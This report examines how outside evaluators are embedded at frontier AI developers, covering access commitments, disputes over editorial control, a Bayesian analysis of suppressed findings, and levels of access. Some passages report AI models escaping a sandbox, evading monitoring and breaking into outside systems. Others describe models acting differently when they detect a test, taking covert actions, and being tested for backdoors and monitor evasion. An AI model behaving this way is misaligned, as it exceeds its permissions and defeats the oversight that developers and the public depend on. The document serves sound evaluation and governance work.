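# Outside Evaluators at AI Companies: Access Commitments and Contract Terms Against Suppressing Unfavourable Findings

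## What outside evaluators do and what the developers promised in 2026

Outside evaluators are organisations that test artificial intelligence models, or examine the safety practices around them, without belonging to the company that built them. They evaluate Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the few other developers that train and run the most capable models, known as frontier models. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access comparable to an employee's. Both companies also accepted, in slightly different words, that evaluators should control what they publish.

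Developers need to make a separate promise about publication because evaluators depend on them for nearly everything, including the model, computing time, documents and often permission to speak. A developer that dislikes a finding can block, edit, redact or delay it, or rule out the test that would have produced it. The evaluator's contract largely determines how easily the developer can suppress findings in any of these ways.

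### Testing from outside

The field is small and consists mostly of nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) carried out the first assessment on a frontier developer's premises, at Anthropic in March 2026. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers to pursue its own goals. Transluce builds software for analysing what AI agents have done, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. Some governments also have evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute contributed an evaluation to the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

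*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the pattern that most work by outside evaluators on frontier models has followed. Before a release, the developer gives the evaluator remote access, through an API, to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). The evaluator sends it questions and scenarios and analyses the responses. The developer then reports the results, usually in summary, in its system card, the long safety document published with a new model. Evaluators have sometimes received more, such as a version of the model with its refusals removed or a model the developer uses only internally. Black-box access shows the evaluator only a model's outputs, while grey-box access also shows some of its internals. White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training produces) and its activations (the values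 it computes as it runs).

Developers still largely decide for themselves whether outside testing happens. Anthropic's safety policy provides for tests by external parties "as appropriate", as Charnock and colleagues note, and OpenAI's policy provides for independent evaluation "when available and feasible". Developers also write the system cards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded in a September essay that this is a weakness. He wrote that the company's model cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

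Evaluators also face a scientific problem that better access only partly solves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results carry over to settings other than the one tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who co-wrote *Embedded Assessments*, told NPR that results get noisier as evaluators move from a single model to a system of several agents.

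### What a remote test misses

A test through an API shows how a model responds when an outsider sends it prompts. Inside the developer, the same model may work as an agent that writes code, has permissions on company systems and helps to build its successor, while other software monitors it for misbehaviour. The danger depends as much on the permissions and monitoring as on the model. A developer could build a replica of its internal systems for remote evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the evaluators would struggle to verify the copy and the real systems change all the time. Developers also use their models internally before releasing them, so a test just before release can come after exposure to the risk has begun.

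Incidents in summer 2026 made this a practical concern. In July, models in internal testing at OpenAI escaped from their sandbox (a sealed test environment), evaded monitoring and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research later investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, and in August the press reported a similar break-in by a Meta model. In each case the fault lay at least partly in the test environment or its monitoring, and an evaluator with only API access cannot inspect either.

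The proposed remedy is embedded assessment, in which evaluators work with the developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices, much as inspectors do in banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses. The term "employee-like access" has to specify which employees, since a salesperson at an AI company may see nothing of how it trains its models. Charnock and colleagues compare the evaluator with staff who do similar risk assessments, or with senior alignment researchers, who study whether a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends.

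### The promises of September

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) set out a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The first step is to embed evaluators in AI companies, because outsiders need a way to verify that a company is keeping its commitments on pace. The later steps are coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. Each frontier company would give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team from an organisation such as METR. The team would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess the alignment of both training processes and finished models. Amodei called on governments to require the same of other companies and wrote that "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now." In *Anthropic grants outside evaluators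 permanent access to the company*, Nolan (2026) described the access as permanent.

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), a Spanish-language account of the essay, reports that evaluators would have a desk in the offices, an access badge, company computers, and permissions comparable to those of the internal teams that assess risk. They would also have direct access to employees and could publish their conclusions without editorial control by Anthropic. The company would keep the right to redact sensitive information before publication, but Amodei ruled out removing a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

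Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He added that OpenAI would also take in independent evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Within days, OpenAI issued a statement on how such assessments should work. According to the summary in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence" and control their findings. The developer and assessor should agree on scope and access before testing starts, and should disclose methods and conflicts of interest. The developer may protect sensitive information.

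The two commitments are similar, but they differ in ways that matter for a contract. Charnock and colleagues attribute an ongoing arrangement only to Anthropic's chief executive, and a company can honour a promise of employee-like access with a project of a few months. OpenAI's condition that both sides agree on scope beforehand is ordinary project planning, but it also gives the developer a say in what evaluators may look for. On publication, "editorial independence" is looser than Amodei's wording, which denies the company a specific power. A developer could let an assessor reach its conclusions independently and still insist on approving what it publishes.

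Both commitments were also public statements, one in an essay and the other in a post on X, and no evaluator was a party to either.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump met the leaders of large AI companies and presented the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which many sources still call xAI) signed it. NPR reports that the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

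The Accord brought four more companies to some form of outside review. But the clause NPR quotes doesn't use the word "embedded" or mention employee-like access, and it lets companies choose between an auditor and an evaluator. Under that wording alone, a company could hire a firm to read its safety policies for a week and claim to have complied. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, later cited the Accord as advocating steps similar to his own across the industry, which is a generous reading of the clause.

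### The evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators had published their terms eleven days before the Accord. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluation organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, and it already had a general standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, which dates from December 2025. Its open letter of 18 September carried more than 100 signatures from researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations, and Transluce's *Governance* page later put the number above 200. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) want all frontier companies to embed evaluators. They want the assessments to cover the models, any significant incident of real-world harm, and the companies' practices in training, deployment, oversight, operations and safeguards. To be credible, they argue, such work needs strong protection against interference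 from the company under assessment. Their conditions include these:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, and they disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. No frontier company may own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and the evaluator may accept no payment or reward that depends on what it finds.
- **Differing viewpoints.** Each company embeds several organisations with deep technical expertise across the priority risk areas. It allows and encourages them to make known where their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees.
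- **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose how they worked and what they found, what kind of access they had, and on what terms the company let them in. The company actively helps them to do so.

Openness about the terms may be the most useful item on this list for an outside reader, who cannot otherwise tell how much weight to give a favourable report. Such a report is stronger evidence if the evaluator could look anywhere and publish anything than if the contract limited it to two systems and a summary.

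The rule on commercial ties soon ran into a problem. Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. But Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out in light of the Forum's letter.

The Forum also has an interest in the outcome. Its members do this work for a living, and Transluce was among the organisations that OpenAI chose in November. The evaluators who wrote the conditions stand to gain if developers accept them, though that doesn't make the conditions wrong.

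### Promised, endorsed and left open

By the end of September, two companies had promised embedded evaluators. Anthropic's promise was more specific: it included a comparator for access, set no end date and limited redaction. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI had agreed to some kind of outside auditor or evaluator. Other statements were only endorsements. Musk's full reply to Amodei was "Dario is right", and Outlook India notes that he outlined no policy of his own. Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support, and the Forum's letter cites a post by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the calls for embedding that encouraged its signatories.

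The pledges left many details undefined. CNBC's list included who would pay the evaluators, how much access they would have and to whom they would report, and Anthropic acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding were not settled. Writing after the pledges, Charnock and colleagues listed seven design questions that developers and evaluators still had to resolve: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms they work, how they disclose findings, and where they take a serious concern that the company ignores. Apollo Research, an evaluator, wrote in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development.

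The commitment on editorial control had looked settled, but within weeks it was in doubt. Two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said redacting confidential information was its standard practice. The sources are anonymous, and one of them thought Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October. But Anthropic's own answer confirms that it reserved a right to approve some evaluators' reports, which is hard to reconcile with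 a promise to publish "without editorial control".

### Timeline

- **4 December 2025:** The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1.
- **March 2026:** METR carries out a pilot assessment inside Anthropic.
- **July and August 2026:** OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face; METR and Redwood Research investigate on site.
- **12 September:** Amodei commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Altman follows for OpenAI.
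- **18 September:** The AI Evaluator Forum publishes its open letter.
- **29 September:** Six companies sign the White House Accord.
- **October:** Reuters reports the dispute over editorial control. OpenAI dismisses three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to a spokesperson; two of them tell the public that they believe the reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators.
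- **16 November:** OpenAI signs agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internals of models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge.
- **November:** Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and he proposes that legislation include them.
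- **3 December:** Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, attacks the conflict-of-interest rules in AEF-1, which in his view miss recent employment at a developer and pending job offers.

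## How a power to suppress findings changes what a favourable report is worth

If a developer with editorial control could have turned an unfavourable report into a favourable one, readers of a favourable report have to allow for the chance that it did. The developer therefore loses credibility even if it never uses this power. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the loss.

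The loss to the reader depends on whether suppression leaves them with a misleading report or with none. If the developer edits the text, redacts it without marking the redactions or prohibits the crucial test, the reader gets a favourable report where an honest and complete one would have been unfavourable. If the developer blocks or delays the report, the reader has nothing, though in the case of delay only until the report is released. A developer with several evaluators can also block the unfavourable reports and publish a favourable one.

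### An invented example

Suppose that 20% of new models have a serious flaw, and that an evaluator reports unfavourably on 80% of the flawed models and, by mistake, on 10% of the sound ones. These figures are hypothetical and apply throughout this section unless stated otherwise.

Out of 1,000 models, 200 have the flaw and 800 are sound. The evaluator reports unfavourably on 160 of the flawed models and 80 of the sound ones, 240 in all. The other 760 reports are favourable, and 40 of them are about flawed models. If no reports are suppressed, someone who reads a favourable report should put the chance of a flaw at 40 in 760, or 5.3%, down from 20% before the report. After an unfavourable report, the chance is 160 in 240, or 66.7%.

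Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the counting:

P(flaw | favourable) = P(favourable | flaw) × P(flaw) ÷ P(favourable) = 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 0.76 = 0.053

The favourable report is good evidence that a model is sound because flawed models rarely get one (20% of the time) and sound models usually do (90%). Editing weakens this evidence by bringing the two rates closer together, and if the rates were equal, a favourable report would be no evidence.

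### Reports that turn favourable

If the developer edits half of the unfavourable reports, picked at random, into favourable ones, the favourable pile gains reports on 80 flawed models and 40 sound ones. It then holds 880 reports, 120 of them on flawed models, so the chance of a flaw after a favourable report is 13.6%. If the developer edits all of them, every model gets a favourable report and the chance of a flaw is 20%, the same as before the reader saw any report.

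| Share of unfavourable reports edited | Favourable reports | Of these, on flawed models | Chance of a flaw after a favourable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 760 | 40 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 784 | 56 | 7.1% |
| 25% | 820 | 80 | 9.8% |
| 50% | 880 | 120 | 13.6% |
| 75% | 940 | 160 | 17.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% |

Editing even one unfavourable report in ten raises the remaining risk by more than a third. The table also applies when a reader is unsure of the developer's character. If the reader thinks the developer is equally likely to edit every unfavourable report or none, the remaining risk is again 13.6%. This doubt gives even an honest developer a reason to give up the power. Readers of a report that Anthropic had the right to approve have to guess how often the company would use that right.

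A real report is harder to reverse than one in this example because it contains evidence and reasoning, and a careful reader may notice that the conclusion doesn't fit them. A developer could more easily soften a conclusion or drop one result, but this can mislead readers who look only at the conclusion as much as a reversal would.

Ruling out a test has much the same effect as editing the report. Suppose the developer keeps evaluators away from one system, and they catch only 40% of flawed models instead of 80%. They report favourably on 120 flawed models and 720 sound ones, so a model with a favourable report has a 14.3% chance of being flawed. Guaranteeing the evaluators editorial control would not have helped, because nobody altered their reports.

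Better access does little good if the developer can still edit the results. Suppose that working inside the company lets evaluators catch 95% of flawed models. With no suppression, the chance of a flaw after a favourable report falls from 5.3% to 1.4%. If the developer edits half of the unfavourable reports into favourable ones, the same improvement lowers that chance only from 13.6% to 12.1%.

### One favourable report out of three

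A developer can also get a favourable report without editing what any evaluator writes. Suppose it hires three evaluators, each as accurate as before, who make mistakes independently. If any of their reports are favourable, the developer publishes one of those and does not mention the other two reports.

A flawed model gets three unfavourable reports with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, so the developer has at least one favourable report to publish in the other 48.8% of cases. For a sound model, the figure is 99.9%. Among 1,000 models, about 98 flawed and 799 sound ones would therefore have a published favourable report, and a model with such a report would have a 10.9% chance of being flawed. With ten evaluators instead of three, that chance would be 18.2%.

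Some of the hidden reports would have reversed the reader's conclusion. If two of the three evaluators reported unfavourably, the chance of a flaw is 78%, yet the public sees only a favourable report, just as it would if all three had approved the model. Real evaluators may share methods and blind spots, in which case the developer would gain less from choosing which report to publish. If all three always reached the same verdict, it would gain nothing from hiring the extra two.

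The 10.9% figure also applies to a reader who knows there were three evaluators. A reader who believes there was only one will put the chance at 5.3%, about half the correct figure.

### Reports that never appear

If the developer instead blocks every unfavourable report and edits none, the favourable reports that appear are as trustworthy as ever, and a reader of one can still put the chance of a flaw at 5.3%. Readers lose the findings on the models whose reports were blocked. What they can infer when a model has no published report depends on whether they know it was evaluated.

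Suppose evaluators examine only half of the 1,000 models, chosen without regard to whether they have the flaw, and readers cannot tell which half. Readers then see no report on the 500 models that nobody examined, 100 of them flawed, or on the 120 whose unfavourable reports the developer blocked, 80 of them flawed. A model with no published report therefore has a 29% chance of being flawed (180 in 620). That is higher than the 20% rate across all the models, but few customers or regulators would act on the difference.

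If readers know that this model was evaluated, they can exclude the 500 unexamined models from the calculation. The chance is then 80 in 120, or 66.7%, the same as if they had read the unfavourable report, so the developer has not hidden the verdict by blocking the report.

### The unravelling argument

Two economists argued in 1981 that a seller who is allowed to hide bad news but not to lie normally gains nothing by hiding it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may put any true label on a box or leave it blank. If the label promises at least six apples, a buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. By the same reasoning, a buyer can conclude that a blank box is empty. Because buyers assume the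 worst that the label allows, the seller does best to state the full number.

The argument is called unravelling because concealment ends one step at a time. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) illustrates it with films whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Suppose studios hide every film below 50 from the critics. Moviegoers work out that hidden films average 25, so every studio with a film above 25 does better to show it. Moviegoers then expect hidden films to average 12.5, more studios show theirs, and in the end only the very worst films stay hidden.

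Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them, and proves that he gains nothing by concealment if the buyer understands his strategy. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he conceals something only if the buyer's estimate of quality ends up at least as high as it would be with full disclosure. But a buyer who understands the strategy is right on average, so concealment cannot raise the average estimate over all products. Since it never lowers an estimate and doesn't raise the average, it cannot raise any single estimate either.

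Grossman was asking whether the law needs to make sellers disclose information when it already forbids them to lie. Applied to AI evaluations, the argument would make contract terms against blocking reports unnecessary, because even if a developer kept the right to block any report, readers would infer that the ones it blocked were unfavourable.

### Where the argument fails

The argument works only if lying is ruled out, and it fails if a company can edit the report. In Milgrom's model, product demonstrations or truth-in-advertising laws could keep the salesman honest. AI evaluations rely largely on the evaluator's editorial control for this. Without it, readers cannot take published reports at face value, and sceptical readers have no reliable reports against which to judge a company's silence.

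**Uncertainty about whether evidence exists.** Buyers in the basic model can also verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom acknowledges that this is an extreme assumption and suggests relaxing it by leaving the buyer unsure how many facts the salesman has. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) uses a version of this problem to explain why managers withhold forecasts they could release without harming the business. Investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who has none.

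In the invented example, silence becomes more suspicious as evaluation becomes more common, even if nobody announces individual assessments. If evaluators examine 10% of models, silence leaves a 21.2% chance of a flaw, and blocking a report does the developer almost no harm. If they examine 90%, silence leaves a 51.9% chance. A later model by Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, gives the corresponding result for the firm's behaviour: the more likely investors are to know whether the firm has received information, the worse the news has to be before the firm withholds it.

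**Innocent reasons for silence.** An evaluator may run out of time, or its tests may be inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays quiet about bad ones. Buyers cannot tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive test, so they think better of the product than they should. Suppose that one evaluation in five ends without a conclusion, equally often for flawed and sound models. Even readers who know that an evaluation took place should then put the chance of a flaw after silence at 42.9%, well below 66.7%. Trade secrets have a similar effect. A developer might hold back a mildly favourable report because publishing it would reveal secrets worth more than the good news, and any developer with a bad report can claim the same motive.

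Readers have limited time, and Milgrom considers a version of the model in which the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer, who is rational and knows how many facts exist, assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. But a customer who skims the summary of one assessment in a system card may not ask whether there were others.

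### Whether readers draw the inference

Films provide some evidence from a real market, since studios normally show them to critics before release but sometimes withhold them. In their 2013 paper, Brown and colleagues examined all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American theatres from 2000 to 2009. Studios had withheld 163 of them from critics. In later reviews, these films ranked on average about 32 percentile points below the others, so moviegoers had good reason to be suspicious when a studio withheld a film.

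Many moviegoers apparently did not suspect that films hidden from critics were likely to be poor. An earlier paper, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), *To Review or Not to Review?*, found that hiding a film from critics was associated with 10 to 30% higher domestic box-office revenue in a set of 1,303 films. The comparison in the 2013 paper allowed for a film's ratings, budget, advertising and genre, among other things. If moviegoers had correctly guessed the quality of the hidden films, those films should have earned no premium. Fans also gave them systematically lower ratings than the critics' scores would suggest, as one would expect if they had bought their tickets hoping for something better.

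Brown and colleagues warn that they have no evidence that hiding a film from critics causes the premium, since studios choose which films to hide and probably choose those that stand to gain. An acclaimed film would probably not earn more without its reviews. The premium was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero in 2000–2005, when studios hid about 6% of films. It was clearer in 2006–2009, when they hid about 18%. Studios may have gradually learned how little moviegoers suspected.

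The 2013 paper explains the pattern with a model in which people reason to different depths. The least strategic moviegoers think that studios hide films at random, so they expect a hidden film to be average. This model fits the data better than one in which everybody reasons perfectly. A reader reasons like the least strategic moviegoers if they know that an evaluator has examined an AI model, hear nothing about the findings, and still leave their estimate of the chance of a flaw at 20%.

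Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of selection. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers, who then guessed based on what was disclosed or on the lack of disclosure. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback on their guesses.

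The last condition is hard to meet for AI, because someone who reads about a new model gets feedback only if a flaw later comes to light, and by then a newer model may have replaced it. Professional readers such as regulators and journalists may do better than experimental subjects or film audiences, but neither study tested them.

### Facts that a contract has to make public

For silence to be informative, readers need to know a few things that the developer's contract can either release or keep secret.

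- **That the evaluation has begun.** The announcement has to come before anyone knows the result. A developer that announces evaluations afterwards can announce only those that went well, a problem familiar from drug trials.
- **How many evaluators are taking part, and who they are.** The list has to include those who leave early. OpenAI's naming of four organisations in November gives readers a list to check published reports against.
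- **When a report is due.** Without a date, readers cannot tell a blocked report from a late one, and a developer can delay until everyone has adopted the model.
- **Why no report has appeared.** This explanation should come from the evaluator, because a developer with something to hide would give an innocent reason. If the evaluator confirms that its tests were inconclusive, the chance of a flaw in the example goes back to 20%. If it confirms that it reached a conclusion and the developer blocked it, the chance is 66.7%.

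Readers of a published report also need to know who had the final say over the text and which tests the developer ruled out. Otherwise they cannot tell which row of the table applies, or whether the evaluator could have found the flaw. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators disclose their terms of access addresses part of this need.

A developer can release these facts without giving away how its models work, so trade secrecy is a weak reason for withholding them. Releasing them also limits the harm from an exit clause, provided that the evaluator may announce that the developer has used it. Since many readers fail to draw conclusions from silence, the evaluator should state outright that it finished its assessment and that the developer did not allow publication. Even then, the public would learn only that something is probably wrong. Outside researchers would still not know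 what the flaw is, and customers could not judge whether it matters for their use of the model.

A developer's choice of terms can be evidence of whether it intends to mislead. Grossman extends his argument to products whose quality is too costly to describe or verify. Sellers of these products can offer a warranty against breakdown instead, and buyers who see less than a full warranty conclude that the seller is trying to mislead them. A promise not to suppress findings works somewhat like a warranty, so a developer that refuses to make one when its competitors have done so invites the same suspicion. The inference is weaker for developers, because they may refuse out of honest concern about secrets or security. Readers can draw it only if the terms are public.

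## Access to premises, models, staff and records

Editorial control protects only the findings that evaluators make. How much they can find depends on the access the developer gives them to the model, the systems that train and monitor it, the people who run those systems, and the records they keep.

### What evaluators can do with a model

Remote queries can turn up dangerous abilities that appear under ordinary questioning, but they are a poor way of showing that a model lacks them. Evaluators can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, and the results depend on their skill in drawing an ability out. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, set out what else a developer could provide. (Jacob Charnock is also the first author of *Embedded Assessments*.)

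Several useful additions still count as black-box access. A developer can supply a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. If the released model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the evaluator can't tell whether it is able to, but the helpful-only version will attempt the task. The developer can also switch off the classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous prompts and answers. And it can show the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which helps evaluators distinguish a refusal from a failure.

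Grey-box access includes log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next piece of text. Evaluators can use them to estimate how often a model gives a dangerous answer, with fewer samples than they would need for a comparable estimate made by asking repeatedly and counting. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on the evaluator's own data, can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. This gives evaluators a better idea of the most harm a model could do, especially if customers will also be able to fine-tune it.

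With white-box access, evaluators can read and change a model's activations while it runs, and fine-tune the model for any goal they choose. They can search for internal patterns associated with lying, or attack the model by altering its internal state instead of its prompt. On openly available models, these attacks have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting missed. But according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had piloted such attacks on a closed frontier model as of January 2026. They also warn that one kind of access rarely makes up for the lack of another. For example, a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, is very hard to find by prompting, even for an evaluator who has the full training dataset.

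Giving evaluators checkpoints from the middle of training takes the developer little effort, because it can use the same API as for a finished model and training can continue during the tests. Checkpoints matter because the final model may show no signs of scheming even if earlier versions did. *Embedded Assessments* (Charnock et al.) explains that these signs can increase during training and then disappear from view if the model stops writing out the reasoning behind its scheming or learns to phrase it innocently. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3 model, the rate at which it remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%, an increase that an evaluator with only the finished model would not have seen.

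### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper written with the auditing institute AVERI, cites this as the main reason to give evaluators more than API access. Several recent models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, have speculated in their chain of thought that they were being tested. Apollo is most concerned about tests for deception, because a deceptive model that recognised the test could appear harmless until it was released.

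Apollo's clearest evidence comes from an experiment it ran with OpenAI on o3. The researchers edited the model's chain of thought and measured how often it then took covert actions. Removing reasoning about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and in a separate comparison, inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Outsiders with ordinary API access could not have run this experiment, because they cannot edit a model's reasoning.

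Reading the chain of thought is not enough either, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic found signs of unspoken test awareness in the activations of its Mythos Preview model at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

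Apollo Research asks for access to raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, models with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested during its own testing, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have equivalent controls.

Apollo urges evaluators to assume that models always know when they are being tested and that this materially affects every black-box result. The rates it cites are far below 100%, so they do not support so strong an assumption, and Apollo would itself use the access it asks for. But evaluators cannot know in advance whether a model will recognise their test, and the resulting error mostly favours the developer. A black-box finding of a dangerous ability stands whether or not the model recognised the test, but a favourable report is less reliable if the model might have recognised it.

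### Monitoring, source code and training environments

Evaluators who can use a developer's live monitoring systems can check how much of its agents' activity the monitors cover and test whether disguised misbehaviour gets past them. They can also follow an alert to see whether it reaches a reviewer in time to prevent harm. Without this access, they would have to rely on the developer's reported coverage and catch rates.

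Source code shows how the developer decides which activity to monitor, and a mistake in that code can leave a whole category of work unmonitored. METR found a flaw of this general kind at Anthropic and said it was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Evaluators with access to several connected systems can also find faults in how those systems interact, which testing each one separately would miss. Records of agents' permissions and credentials show which data and computing power the agents can reach, and evaluators can test whether the agents can obtain more.

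Training data can show evaluators what a model may have learned. If they know how much of it concerns pathogens or hacking, for example, they can direct their tests accordingly. Training environments are simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards for success. If a model can earn the reward by cheating, training may teach it to cheat. Evaluators can check for this by trying to exploit a random sample of environments. Developers regard these environments as valuable secrets, but Charnock and colleagues report Apollo's argument that such material is sensitive mainly in bulk, so a small sample would give away little.

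Tests on live systems can set off false alarms or disrupt real work. Developers could label evaluators' traffic so that staff can filter out the resulting alerts, but this would spoil a test of how staff respond to an alert they believe is real.

### Staff, messages and documents

Evaluators need a lot of information that only staff can provide, such as which safeguards engineers trust, which procedures their colleagues skip and which problems nobody has had time to fix. Interviews let evaluators compare the official account with what staff see in practice. Demonstrations let them watch each step of a process and design better tests of it. By attending meetings, they can see how the company decides to release a model or respond to an incident, and whether it follows its written rules.

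Internal messaging channels such as Slack can provide similar evidence, but they also contain personal information and commercial plans unrelated to safety. Staff who know evaluators are reading may censor themselves or move to a private channel. Messages from before the company announced the assessment are probably more candid, so access to only new messages is much less useful to evaluators.

Documents help evaluators check the developer's claims and decide where to look next. An incident log shows whether safeguards caught real misbehaviour and what staff did about it. Evaluators can test each premise of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Transcripts of the developer's own tests may reveal that a reassuring result came from weak attacks. Decision records and board minutes help evaluators check whether executives had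 seen a warning before they approved a release.

No source of evidence is reliable enough alone. If a policy requires staff to review every serious alert within an hour, the log shows whether they did so for the alerts it contains. An engineer may mention alerts that never reached the log, and a live test can show whether the monitor raises an alert at all.

### Two scales for describing access

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define "appropriate". In January, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to make the term more concrete. They match AL1 to what the Code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods. Each level includes everything in the one before.

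| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, available tools, statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model selects text, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings for tools and data access | At least 20 business days |
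| AL3 | Full access to activations and other internals, fine-tuning towards any goal, direct access to classifiers | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, safety datasets, rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days |

AL1 might suit a minor update, AL2 a model with a significant jump in abilities, and AL3 a model whose release depends on the result. According to the paper, AL2 was clearly already feasible for frontier developers.

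These levels apply to tests of a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) considers audits of the whole company and how much confidence they can support. Each of its AI Assurance Levels (AALs) adds to the access given at the previous level.

| Level | Length | Access to systems | Access to the organisation | What evaluators may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box queries to several versions, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Organisation chart, written statements, interviews with key staff | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
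| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | Authority to examine any system, process or decision; relevant internal messages | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
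| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspection of weights, checks on the hardware itself | Several independent teams, short-notice inspections of premises | Entirely new methods of evasion |

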